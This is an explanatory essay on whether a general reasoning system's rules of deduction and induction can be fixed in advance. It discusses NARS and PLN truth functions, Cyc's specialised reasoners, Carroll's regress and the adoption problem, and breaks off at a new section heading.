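# Can the Rules of Induction and Deduction Be Fixed in Advance for a General Reasoning System?

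## What does it mean to fix a system's rules of inference in advance?

A general reasoning system is a computer program meant to draw conclusions about any subject its users bring to it, rather than a single one such as chess. It does this using inference rules, which are procedures for deriving new beliefs from those it already holds. Logicians commonly sort these rules into deduction, whose conclusions must be true if the premises are true, and induction and abduction, whose conclusions can be false even then. The system's builders must decide which rules to hard-code, meaning to write them in so that the system cannot change them, and which to let the system learn or alter. Philosophers argued about whether induction is justified long before computers existed, and much of that argument applies to this decision. Builders must also consider time, since a rule that a programmer can write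 in an afternoon may take a machine very long to discover.

In the mid-2000s, two programmers argued about whether to fix a system's rules of inference in advance. They were writing on a mailing list for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software with something like the breadth of human thought. Yan King Yin, who signed himself YKY, proposed to hardwire the rules "for efficiency's sake". Will Pearson was trying to build a system that could modify as much of itself as possible.

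YKY wanted to hardwire the rules of thinking to keep the first AGI design as simple as possible. He argued that people already know these rules and that they are "pretty immutable", so there was no reason to make a machine learn them again. He conjectured that deduction, induction and abduction are sufficient for intelligence, and challenged Pearson to name an inference to which none of them applied. The system would still have to discover concepts for itself, including ones as basic as number, addition and "greater than".

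Pearson replied that the methods of inference work as long as everything reaches them in the right form, but that the translation of experience into that form always needs changing. Since inference depends so heavily on the translation, he preferred to treat the two as one package and keep all of it open to change. He also thought a programmer would very likely get the assumptions about the world wrong. This view drew on the no-free-lunch theorems, which, as Wolpert (2020) puts it in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, prove that all induction algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems. YKY doubted that the theorems mattered much in practice, because every learning algorithm generalises in some way, and that way might turn out to be good enough.

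People who wear prisms that invert their view of the world adapt after some weeks. Pearson took this as evidence that the brain modifies itself at a low level. YKY replied that experience had changed the brain but not its way of processing, in which neural networks extract features and classify them. Both descriptions fit. Choosing between them requires deciding what counts as the rule and what counts as the material the rule works on, which Pearson and YKY had not done.

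### Deduction, induction and abduction

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. YKY gave the example of a system that sees 100 apples, each of them red or green, and concludes that apples come in only two varieties. The conclusion is false, because yellow apples exist, even though all 100 observations were correct. This risk of drawing a false conclusion from true observations distinguishes induction from deduction.

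Suppose that every apple dropped on stone bruises, and that somebody dropped this apple on stone. We can deduce that this apple has a bruise, and if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Abduction is the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. If we observe that this apple has a bruise, and we know that apples dropped on stone bruise, we can infer that perhaps somebody dropped it on stone, though a shopper's thumb could also have caused the bruise.

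Deduction, induction and abduction rearrange the same three parts, as Hayes (1997) showed in a message to another discussion list. The parts are a law (everything in a certain set has a certain property), a case (this thing is in the set) and a result (this thing has the property). Deduction infers the result from the law and the case, induction infers the law from many cases and their results, and abduction infers the case from the law and the result. This scheme is somewhat too narrow, since a scientist looking for an explanation often has to invent the law as well.

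Pei Wang, an AI researcher whose reasoning system NARS has all three kinds written in by hand, gives them an exact form in the inference chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Write S → P for "S is a kind of P", and let M be a term that both premises share:

- deduction: from S → M and M → P, conclude S → P
- induction: from M → S and M → P, conclude S → P
- abduction: from S → M and P → M, conclude S → P

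The three patterns differ only in the position of M, but that position greatly affects how certain the conclusion can be. In deduction, as the premises approach absolute truth, so does the conclusion. In the other two patterns, even perfect premises provide only one unit of positive evidence, so the conclusion's truth-value approaches only ⟨1, 0.5⟩. The first number means that all the evidence so far is favourable, and the second is the system's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's designer had to choose how much one piece of evidence should change that confidence, because the meaning of "induction" does not determine the amount.

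If deduction covers every inference that cannot fail, and induction and abduction together cover nearly every reasonable inference that can, it is not surprising that no counterexample to YKY's conjecture comes to mind. The three categories may well be a complete classification, but a programmer working from them would still have most of the work to do.

### What a designer can fix

A designer who hardwires a system's rules might be fixing any of at least five things: the inference rules, the starting beliefs, the prior, the representation, or the control procedure that determines which rule to apply next.

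Ben Goertzel separates rules from starting beliefs in *Structure of Intelligence* (1993). He defines D(I,T) as everything that can be built from a set I of assumptions using a set T of transformations. Applying one transformation to the assumptions yields elements of depth one, applying a transformation to those yields elements of depth two, and so on. On this account, deductive reasoning means constructing elements of D(I,T). Two systems with the same T but different I will reason identically and disagree about the world. A designer can therefore fix T and leave I open to correction, which is close to what YKY had in mind.

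The same information can be either a belief or a rule of inference, however. A programmer may store "bruised apples have fallen" as a sentence among the system's beliefs, or may write a procedure that goes straight from "bruised" to "fallen". The two usually give the same answers. The difference matters when the sentence is false, because a system that can revise only its beliefs can drop the sentence but not the procedure.

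A prior is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. It is separate from the rule of inference, though the two are easily confused, and systems with different priors can reach opposite conclusions from the same rule and evidence. Suppose two systems use Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each. One hypothesis is that all apples are red or green, and the other is that 5 percent are yellow. Both systems see 100 apples picked at random, none of them yellow. The probability of that outcome is 1 under the two-colour hypothesis and 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.006, under the yellow hypothesis. A system that began with even odds now assigns a probability of 99.4 percent to there being only two colours. A system that began by assigning 99.9 percent to the yellow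 hypothesis, perhaps because its designer had seen yellow apples at a market, still assigns it about 86 percent.

Representation is the vocabulary and format into which experience must be put before the rules can act on it. Pearson's complaint centred on representation, and Wang raised a version of it with YKY in January 2007. YKY had claimed that one can collect knowledge for a system separately from choosing its methods of inference. Wang objected that a format's quality depends largely on the inference it supports, so nobody treats the two as separable. YKY (2007) replied that facts written for deduction in first-order predicate logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not", could also serve induction and abduction through external algorithms. He said that the collection of facts therefore does not determine the inference engine.

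He was right about that much, but a format can work with many engines and still prevent all of them from reaching some conclusions. Pearson gave the example of a system that studies astronomical data and comes across a new type of star whose colour varies slightly. If the system's records allow only one colour per star, the new star shows up as a pair of conflicting entries or as a measuring error. A rule of induction applied only to those records can generalise about red stars and white stars, but it won't arrive at the class of stars that change colour. YKY granted that a system must be able to form new concepts, which committed him to leaving at least part of the representation open.

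The apple example has a milder form of the same problem. The system found two varieties because somebody had it sort by colour. If it had sorted by sweetness, or by the tree each apple grew on, the same rule would have returned a different number for the same fruit. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, Marvin Minsky doubted that any single format would be enough. He held that purely numerical networks reason badly, that purely symbolic systems cannot represent the loose and approximate connections from which new hypotheses come, and that a versatile system needs a larger architecture that manages several kinds of representation at once. If he is right, a designer who permanently settles on one format has already restricted what the rules can achieve, however sound they are.

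The remaining question is control, meaning which inferences the system makes and when. Goertzel's D(I,T) is an unordered set of everything the system could conclude, so it doesn't specify what to conclude first. YKY ran into this problem when he read Wang's work. He pointed out that from "I read a lot of books" and "I hate my mom", a system with Wang's induction rule may infer that people who read a lot of books hate their mothers. The inference fits the induction pattern exactly, with "I" as the shared term. One such guess does no harm, but any two facts about the same person yield one in each direction, so 1,000 facts about a single person give 999,000 candidate generalisations. YKY worried that so much speculation would take time away from everyday deduction. He proposed building the deductive engine first and adding induction later as a separate, computationally intensive process of data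 mining. This decision about control leaves the content of the rules unchanged, but in any system with limited time it determines much of what the system will ever believe.

### Installed, locked and final

A rule of inference can be "fixed" in three senses. It can be installed, meaning that the designer put it in at the start. It can be locked, so that nothing the system does can change it. Or it can be final, meaning that no world the system meets and no task it takes on will ever call for a different rule. YKY's remarks about efficiency and the wheel support installing the rules, and when he called them "pretty immutable" he was claiming that they are final. He gave no separate argument for locking them and probably saw no need for one, since locking a final rule does no harm.

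Installing a rule does not make it final. Suppose a packing house buys a sorting machine whose rule of induction is to treat a pattern as settled, and stop testing for exceptions, once it has held in 100 cases in a row. The local orchards grow only red and green apples, and for years the rule saves time. Then a grower plants a yellow variety. The machine still sorts every apple as red or green, so it drops each yellow one into the bin closer in colour, and because it no longer tests for exceptions, it does not detect the error. The rule worked well while the orchards grew only red and green apples, but now it needs changing. Whether the machine can make the change itself or the owner has to call an engineer depends on whether the rule was also locked.

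A defender of hard-coding can answer that only the machine's conclusion failed, not induction itself. This is partly right, because a false conclusion doesn't by itself show that the rule behind it is wrong. If the machine had kept testing, the yellow apples would have corrected its belief without discrediting its rule. But here the rule included the instruction to stop testing, which prevented that correction. The defender can then propose a more general rule, such as "generalise from observed cases", which may hold in any world where reasoning is useful. To program that rule, though, someone must specify how many cases are enough and which of their properties to generalise, and the rule could prove wrong on either point.

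Pearson (2007) described an economy of programs, each with its own changeable heuristics, in which programs that perform well can overwrite those that do not. He called this a very loose constraint on what the system does, but it leaves a gap, because something has to determine which programs have performed well. A William Pearson who is very probably the same man had already seen this gap in a dissertation, *No Fixed Bias* (2001), which argued that a problem solver free of bias over the long term can have no constant part, "apart from some mechanism to make sure it solves certain problems".

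Avida, a software world in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete, shows how much that remaining piece can matter. Discover's *Testing Darwin* (2005) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted the programs to evolve an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit. They ran the world 50 times for 16,000 generations each, with small rewards for simpler operations, and the operation appeared in 23 of the runs. When they removed the small rewards, it never appeared. The experiment shows that a system with freely changing programs can succeed because of a schedule of rewards that its designers chose. It does not test Pearson's proposal, because he wanted his programs to design their own mutations and the programs in Avida do not.

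Pearson also admitted that a system starting with minimal knowledge might be slow to find the right way to search, which YKY was anxious to avoid. Slowness alone would not refute Pearson, just as one bad guess about apples does not refute YKY. YKY's side has to supply the actual rule, including its prior and its representation, and a reason to think that no world the system could meet would require a different rule. Pearson's side has to explain what standard makes a changed rule better than the one it replaced, and whether the system may change that standard too.

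## How does a system with hand-written rules of inference work?

YKY's side of the argument needs an actual rule of induction, and Pei Wang has supplied one as part of a larger logic. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) treats every belief as open to revision, but the designer writes the logic used to revise them, including the formulas that set how certain each conclusion should be.

### Reasoning without enough knowledge or time

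Wang describes the classical ideal of a reasoning system in *Types of inference systems*, a section of his *A General Theory of Intelligence*. Such a system has axioms, which are true statements that it accepts at the start and never gives up, rules that never lead from truth to falsehood, and an algorithm that settles every question in a finite time. He thinks people can build one only for limited areas of mathematics. Researchers who want to reason about anything else usually relax one of these conditions and keep the others. Wang thinks all three fail because the system has too little knowledge and too few resources for its problems, so he gives them all up.

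*Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) turns this into three requirements. The system must work with a fixed amount of processing power and memory. It must handle problems that can arrive at any moment and whose solutions lose value if they come late. And it must accept input with any content, as long as it is in a format the system can recognise. That last condition matters a lot, because Pearson thought the translation of experience into a recognisable format would always need changing.

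YKY's reason for writing in a logic was that people already know the rules of thinking. Wang (2021) gives a different reason in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*. He argues that the designer cannot know which problems the system will meet, so nobody can equip it with a procedure for each of them. The system therefore needs small general-purpose steps that it can combine as problems arise, and Wang points out that a logic is a set of such steps.

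### Evidence, frequency and confidence

The simplest statement in NARS's formal language, Narsese, is the inheritance statement S → P, which means "S is a kind of P". Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, defines the evidence for such a statement by counting. Each known special case of S counts for the statement if it is also a special case of P, and against it otherwise. Each known generalisation of P counts for it if it also applies to S, and against it otherwise. For example, a red apple is evidence that apples are red things, and so is any property of red things that apples share.

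Write w+ for the amount of positive evidence and w for the total. The truth value of a statement is then a pair of numbers:

- frequency: f = w+/w
- confidence: c = w/(w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence is the amount of evidence divided by what the amount will be after k more pieces arrive. If three apples out of four are red and k is 1, the statement that apples are red has a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. If 75 out of 100 are red, the frequency is the same but the confidence rises to 0.99. Confidence can never reach 1 on a finite amount of evidence, so every belief stays open to revision.

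The designer chooses the constant k. Wang calls it a "personality parameter" and says it is hard, if possible at all, to say which value is best.

### The rules and their truth functions

Each rule has a pattern, which determines the content of the conclusion, and a truth function, which determines how far the premises support it. The functions below come from the 2010 specification. The first premise has the truth value ⟨f1, c1⟩ and the second has ⟨f2, c2⟩.

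| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | M → P, S → M | S → P | f1 f2 | f1 c1 f2 c2 |
| Induction | M → P, M → S | S → P | f1 | f2 c1 c2 / (f2 c1 c2 + k) |
| Abduction | P → M, S → M | S → P | f2 | f1 c1 c2 / (f1 c1 c2 + k) |
| Revision | S → P, S → P | S → P | (w1+ + w2+) / (w1 + w2) | (w1 + w2) / (w1 + w2 + k) |

Revision combines two truth values for the same statement when they come from separate bodies of evidence. It converts each confidence back into an amount of evidence with w = kc/(1 − c), then adds up the evidence. To check that the evidence is separate, the system compares lists of the inputs behind each belief. These lists have a maximum length, so the system will sometimes count the same evidence twice, which Wang accepts as unavoidable when memory is limited.

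He builds most of the other functions by a fixed procedure. He first decides what the conclusion should be when every quantity is either 0 or 1, and finds a combination of "and", "or" and "not" that gives those answers. Several combinations may fit, and he usually takes the simplest one that has an intuitive justification. He then extends it to the numbers in between by treating "and" as multiplication, which assumes that the quantities are independent. The cases with only 0 and 1 don't determine this choice, because taking the smaller of two numbers gives the same answers as "and" there too. A designer who took the smaller number instead would get more confident conclusions from the same premises.

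The deduction function shows how much such choices can matter. Suppose a system has strong evidence that apples are not citrus fruit (frequency 0) and that russets are apples (frequency 1). Most people would conclude that russets are not citrus fruit, which is a valid inference in Aristotle's logic. But Wang's formula also multiplies the confidence by the zero frequency, so this rule gives the conclusion a confidence of zero, which means no evidence either way. He derived the function from the principle that if S is a kind of M and M is a kind of P, then S is a kind of P, and that principle doesn't cover what S is not.

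### A worked example

Wang illustrates the rules with a bird called Tweety. Every input has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to nine pieces of favourable evidence when k has its default value of 1. From "robins are birds" and "Tweety is a robin", deduction yields "Tweety is a bird", with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The system then learns that Tweety is yellow and concludes by induction that robins are yellow. The amount of evidence is again 0.81, but this time the confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. If the system learns of a second yellow robin from separate sources, revision adds the two amounts to get 1.62, which raises the confidence to 1.62/2.62, or about 0.62. Strong generalisations therefore come from combining many weak ones, and this one would need 12 such robins to reach the original inputs' confidence of 0.9.

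The same facts also support "yellow things are robins", again at about 0.45. This is the kind of speculation that bothered YKY. Later evidence, such as a yellow goldfinch, can count against "yellow things are robins" without counting against "robins are yellow". If the system is told that goldfinches are yellow, it also infers by abduction that Tweety may be a goldfinch, again at 0.45. The rule uses only its two premises, so the fact that Tweety is already a robin does not affect the result.

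If k is 10 and everything else stays the same, the single induction has a confidence of 0.81/10.81, or about 0.07, and reaching 0.9 takes 112 robins. This comparison understates the difference, because a confidence of 0.9 now requires 90 pieces of evidence for each premise instead of nine. With the original nine, the premises have a confidence of only 0.47 and the induction about 0.02. Both systems apply the same rule of induction to the same evidence, so the difference in how readily they generalise comes entirely from a constant that the designer picked.

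### What the system can change

The system can revise even the beliefs it was given at the start. In Wang's example, it has deduced with a confidence of 0.73 that Tweety is an animal when a source tells it that Tweety is not (frequency 0, confidence 0.9). Pooling the evidence gives a frequency of 0.23. The system then works backwards through the chain, lowering the frequency of "birds are animals" from 1 to 0.93 and that of "robins are birds" to 0.96. But the new report is the mistaken one here, so a single false claim about one bird has slightly weakened the system's belief that birds are animals.

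NARS can also influence its own thinking. Wang and colleagues describe "mental operations" with which it can lower its confidence in a belief, turn its attention to a concept, or set itself a new task, such as closing a window after noticing the cold. These operations adjust beliefs and priorities but do not rewrite the truth functions. The system also cannot modify its procedures for comparing the certainty of beliefs and dividing time among tasks, which are part of the program code. The researchers say they aim to build in the ability to learn and have the system acquire particular skills through experience.

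In the terms of the previous section, Wang's logic is installed and, for the system, locked, but Wang himself continues to revise it. He calls the 2010 specification "under constant revision" and marks open issues in its footnotes, and he has since published an expanded second edition of his textbook, *Non-axiomatic Logic* (Wang, 2025).

### Justifying a rule by evidence

If a rule of induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, a designer needs another reason to call it valid. Wang changes what "true" means inside the system. In the *NARS* section of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he calls a non-deductive conclusion "true" to the extent that evidence supports it, whatever the facts turn out to be. A rule is valid if the truth value it assigns correctly measures that support. On this view, yellow apples do not discredit a system that had seen only red and green ones,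 because its conclusion accurately summarized its experience.

This is a good defence of how NARS summarises past experience, but it does not explain why the summary should guide what the system does next, which is the philosophical problem of induction. NARS does use its summaries this way. When it chooses between answers to a question, it picks the one with the highest expectation, e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2, which the specification describes as a prediction of how often experience will confirm the statement in the near future. The value of k affects this prediction.

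Wang's course notes, *Inference Rules*, include an example in which one answer has proved right 19 times out of 20 and another n times out of n. According to the notes, how large n must be before the system should prefer the perfect record depends on k, and it can be calculated from the expectation formula. With k = 1, the two records tie at n = 6, so seven successes out of seven are enough. With k = 10, they tie at n = 15, so the system needs 16. Two copies of NARS with the same experience but different values of k can therefore give different answers, and the definition of evidence gives no reason to prefer either.

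### Another designer's rules for the same inferences

Ben Goertzel, who wrote *Structure of Intelligence*, and his colleagues developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), partly to capture what they liked about NARS within ordinary probability theory. PLN has the same patterns of deduction, induction and abduction as NARS. It also gives each statement two numbers, a strength and a confidence, but the strength is an estimated probability. The main difference is that PLN also assigns probabilities to single terms, such as the chance that something picked at random is red, and NARS has no equivalent.

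Suppose that 60 percent of the apples in a crate come from old trees, and that 70 percent of all apples from old trees are red. How likely is an apple from the crate to be red? Wang's deduction function multiplies the two figures and gives a frequency of 0.42. The usual PLN formula starts from the same 0.42 and adds an estimate for the 40 percent of the crate that came from other trees. With A for the crate, B for the old trees and C for red things, it is:

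s(A→C) = s(A→B) s(B→C) + (1 − s(A→B)) (s(C) − s(B) s(B→C)) / (1 − s(B))

If old trees bear a tenth of all apples, the answer is about 0.48 when a fifth of all apples are red and about 0.74 when four fifths are. The formula assumes that being in the crate makes no difference to an apple's colour once we know which kind of tree it came from. For induction, PLN reverses one premise with Bayes' theorem and then applies deduction, so the result also depends on the term probabilities.

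*PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (Goertzel, 2024) compares the two systems when the term probabilities are poorly known. In that case, PLN's formulas reduce roughly to multiplying the strengths. Goertzel found that the systems often give similar values for the product of strength and confidence, though not for either number alone. He reports that the individual rules give extremely different results when the term probabilities are well known.

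However, his worked examples do not quite support the agreement. He attributes to NARS a deduction formula with frequency f1f2/(f1 + f2 − f1f2), which is not the one in Wang's specification, and he sets k to 0.5, although Wang and colleagues require it to be at least 1. The last column below shows his examples recalculated with Wang's 2010 functions and the default k = 1.

| Example | PLN | NARS as Goertzel calculates it | NARS with Wang's functions, k = 1 |
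|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

The deduction results no longer match exactly, and whether the induction results nearly match depends on k. The abduction results move closer together, but no single value of k makes the results agree for both induction and abduction. Agreement requires a k of about 0.50 in the induction example and about 0.79 in the abduction example. PLN and the NARS formula in Goertzel's paper both yield the conclusion that russets are not citrus fruit, while Wang's function yields no conclusion.

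This is a mixed result for YKY's proposal. Wang and Goertzel both wrote down deduction, induction and abduction, and they agree about the patterns, which gives some support to YKY's claim that people already know the rules. But they disagree about how much to believe the conclusions, and a designer has to choose one answer before a program can run. Neither is necessarily mistaken, since Wang's numbers summarise evidence and Goertzel's estimate probabilities. Goertzel also says that PLN is a method for deriving formulas, which differ according to the assumptions the designer finds reasonable. He gives an alternative deduction formula that treats concepts as circles in a space of features, and he regards both its assumption and that of the usual formula as crude.

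### Formulas that the system can train

If designers can't agree on a formula, they could let the system fit one to its experience. In *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019), Potapov, Belikov and colleagues rewrote PLN's rules using PyTorch, a software library for training neural networks. When a chain of inferences ends in a wrong answer, the software traces the error back through every step and slightly adjusts the numbers used in those steps to reduce it.

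The researchers first kept the formula fixed and trained only the beliefs. They drew the colours of apples and bananas from probabilities hidden from the system, which had to infer whether each fruit was red, green or yellow. It used modus ponens, which infers "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Training moved the strength of "if it is an apple, it is green" to the actual proportion of apples that were green, although no one told the system to count them.

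PLN's modus ponens calculates P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)P(not A). The researchers then replaced this formula with a general expression containing four trainable weights, inside a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The system learned a good approximation of the original formula from examples that gave the correct probabilities.

Problems arose when the system had to learn the formula and the beliefs together. It could then store a distorted number for "apples are green" and learn a formula that undid the distortion. Its answers were as accurate as before, but the stored number no longer had a clear meaning, so another rule that used it as a probability would give wrong results. Potapov and colleagues suggest training on a richer set of examples, some of which include the true probabilities. This constrains the formula, but someone must already know those probabilities. The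 designers also still fixed the pattern of modus ponens, the general shape of the formula, the measure of error and the training method. Their experiments cover one rule and a few kinds of fruit, which is too little to tell whether trained formulas would do better than hand-written ones in a large system.

### How well do the fixed rules learn?

*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) provides evidence that YKY would have liked. It compares OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS that Hammer develops, with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Q-learning keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects the entries as it receives rewards. ONA used Wang's induction function with k = 1 to learn rules of the form "if this happens and I do that, the goal follows".

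Both programs received the same simple inputs, such as "ball left" or "enemy aligned", and learned from their own play. On success, the Q-learner received a reward of 1, while ONA received an input indicating that its goal had been met. Each program played each game ten times for 10,000 steps.

| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
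| Pong | share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without the stop action | share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | food collected | 91 | 87 |

The one clear difference is in Pong. A bat that starts moving keeps moving until the player stops it, so what happens next depends on more than the latest observation and action. The Q-learner, a reinforcement learner, has a built-in assumption that these are enough, which is false in Pong, and it never learned to use the stop action. ONA uses the last 20 events and learned the stop action in seven of its ten runs. When Hammer removed the action, the difference disappeared.

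These results show that a system with fixed inference rules can learn a simple skill from scratch about as well as a simple learning algorithm, but not much more. The Q-learner was a basic table-based version of a method from 1989, and the inputs were already in a convenient form. ONA also relied on choices that the logic does not dictate. One was how long to wait before counting a predicted event as having failed to happen. Hammer handled this by adding a little negative evidence at the moment of each prediction.

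More recent work has concentrated on getting ordinary language into the system. DriftScript, a programming language for NARS agents, addresses the difficulty of reading and writing Narsese, which has kept NARS from spreading beyond a community of specialists, according to *DriftScript* (2026). In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) assembled 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each with a translation that ONA can run. ONA runs for 20 inference cycles before it receives the question. The researchers count an answer with a frequency of at least 0.50 as "true", one with a frequency of at most 0.05 as "false", and anything else as "uncertain". They kept only problems for which ONA's answer matched the expected one, so the collection can be used to test a program that translates English into Narsese, but not to measure how often ONA reasons correctly.

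To fit the patterns that ONA can run, Gabriel and Wang translate "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". By that method, "every apple is red or green" becomes "every apple is red" and "every apple is green". They acknowledge that this strengthens the original statement, and that different thresholds or a different number of cycles could change which answers come out as uncertain. The answers NARS gives therefore depend on these choices, even though its logic stays the same.

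### Cyc and the cost of general rules

NARS is small enough to describe in a few tables. Cyc is far larger. A team of about 50 people, led by Doug Lenat, has spent four decades writing common sense into it by hand, as tens of millions of general statements. Cyc's builders have worked with large-scale hand-written inference longer than anyone else, and *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes what they learned.

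The team wanted Cyc to handle nearly anything that people say to each other, so it chose a higher-order logic, a very expressive formal language in which statements can be about other statements. One general theorem prover, a program that searches for a chain of deductions leading to an answer, could in principle work on everything in that language, but it was far too slow. Lenat and Marcus say the team fell into a "trap" by assuming that there would be a single representation for knowledge, because this committed the team to looking for a fast general method of reasoning over that representation, and such a method probably doesn't exist.

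Cyc's developers sped up inference by storing the same knowledge in several forms and writing specialised reasoners for each. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover has to work through a long chain of places, each inside the next. One of Cyc's reasoners computes all such chains in advance and looks up the answer in a single step. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. The general prover remained as a last resort until the team noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off in about 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

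Cyc has had little influence outside the company that makes it, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be because it is a closed system. The account of its inference engine therefore comes from the people who built it, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failure of their own theorem prover. Its general rules of deduction were sound but too slow to use, which is a problem for YKY, who wanted to hardwire the rules for efficiency. When Cyc is too slow at a new job, the team shows its reasoning to human experts, asks how they avoid such a long route, and often writes another reasoner based on the answer. After four decades the designers were still adding rules of inference, even though their standard for a correct deduction had not changed.

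## Must some rules of deduction be built in before anything can be learned?

Cyc's developers added each new reasoner by writing more code. Entering the new rule as another statement would have been easier, and that works for many rules but not for all of them. A system needs some way of getting from a statement to an inference, and adding another statement does not provide one.

### Carroll's regress

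Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue that appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895, gave the classic demonstration. Achilles has a notebook, in which he writes two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

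The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and it challenges Achilles to use logic to make it accept Z. Achilles asks it to grant a third premise, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. Once he has written C down, the Tortoise grants it but still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C, but that is another conditional, so he writes it down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When he says that logic now forces the Tortoise to accept Z, it answers, "Whatever Logic is good enough to tell me is worth writing down". He has to add E, and some months later they have reached step 1,001.

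The Tortoise never applies modus ponens, which would take it from A, B and C to Z. Each premise Achilles adds is a conditional ending in Z, and deriving Z from a conditional requires modus ponens, so the Tortoise never reaches Z, however many premises Achilles adds. Writing down modus ponens in general form ("whenever P and 'if P, then Q' are true, Q is true") would add a step, because the Tortoise would first have to work out what the general statement implies about A, B and C. It would then still have to apply modus ponens to reach Z.

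Z still follows from A and B, but philosophers disagree about what to conclude from the regress. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the introduction to a collection named after the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that Carroll received no reply in his lifetime and that no proposed resolution has won acceptance since. The regress is easy to reproduce on a computer.

### A rule and a statement of the rule

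Suppose that a program's memory contains two lines. The second means that anything dropped on stone bruises:

- dropped(apple7)
- dropped(x) → bruised(x)

Nothing happens. We can add a third line, saying that whenever memory contains "P → Q" and P, it should also contain Q, and still nothing happens. The program has rules stored as data and no interpreter, which is the piece of code that would apply them. A minimal interpreter repeats three steps:

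1. Pick a stored line that has an arrow in it.
2. Look for a value of x that makes the left side match another stored line.
3. Write the right side into memory, with that value in place of x.

Once it runs, the line "bruised(apple7)" appears. Step 2 uses universal instantiation, the rule that takes us from a statement about everything to a statement about one particular thing. Step 3 then uses modus ponens. Neither rule has to be stored as a line in memory, because the interpreter carries out both.

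*Changing Our Logic* (Devitt and Roberts, 2023) describes this as the difference between representing a rule and embodying it. An old mechanical calculator embodies the rules of addition in its working parts and contains no description of them. A modern computer represents many of its rules in memory, but they can govern what it does only because the hardware embodies other rules. The paper adds that one machine could embody any rule that another represents. So modus ponens does not have to be built into the hardware, or located in any other particular place. Carroll's regress excludes only a machine that represents all its rules and embodies none.

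A programmer can store a fact about bruised apples as either a sentence or a procedure, but at least some of the rules for applying stored sentences must be procedures.

### The adoption problem

In 1974 Saul Kripke used a version of Carroll's point against W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, who held that we could revise our logic in response to evidence, as we revise physics. *The Question of Logic* (Kripke, 2024) argues that we cannot adopt a logic as we adopt a scientific hypothesis, because we need logic to draw any consequences from a hypothesis. Romina Padró, who later published as Romina Birman, developed the argument and named it the adoption problem.

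Birman's *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic* defines adoption as a process with two phases. Someone first accepts a basic logical principle and then, in virtue of having accepted it, develops a practice of inferring in accordance with it.

Her example is Harry, who has never inferred by universal instantiation. He believes that all the animals in a certain film talk and that Alex is an animal in the film, but he does not conclude that Alex talks. We tell him that all universal statements imply each of their instances, and he believes us. To make use of this, he would have to reason as follows:

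- All universal statements imply each of their instances.
- "All the animals in the film talk" is a universal statement.
- So "All the animals in the film talk" implies each of its instances.

But this inference is itself a universal instantiation, since it goes from all universal statements to one of them. Harry can't make it, so he can't use the principle, and if he could make it, he wouldn't need the principle.

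Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, present the problem as four theses that cannot all be true. Rearranged as an argument, it runs:

1. To adopt a principle, someone who does not yet infer in accordance with it must start doing so in virtue of accepting it.
2. Accepting a principle can have this effect only if the person first infers from it what it implies about the case at hand.
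3. For some basic principles, that first inference is an instance of the principle itself.
4. Someone who does not yet infer in accordance with such a principle therefore cannot make the first inference.
5. So nobody can adopt these principles.

Universal instantiation and modus ponens are the standard examples of rules that would have to be built in. Kripke suspected that the law of non-contradiction and adjunction, the step from P and Q separately to "P and Q", also belong on the list. Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, traces every step from a stated rule to its conclusion and finds six requirements: instantiation, modus ponens, adjunction, the ability to recognise how sentences fit together, and the two rules that lead from P to "'P' is true" and back. We need the last two because we usually state a rule as a claim about which sentences are true, while our premises are about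 things like cats or apples.

How many rules must be built in depends partly on how the reasoner handles its premises. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) point out in *How to Adopt a Logic* that adjunction is needed only if the reasoner must join several premises into one sentence before applying a rule. A program that keeps its premises as separate lines could learn adjunction by being told the rule.

### Most rules can be learned from a statement

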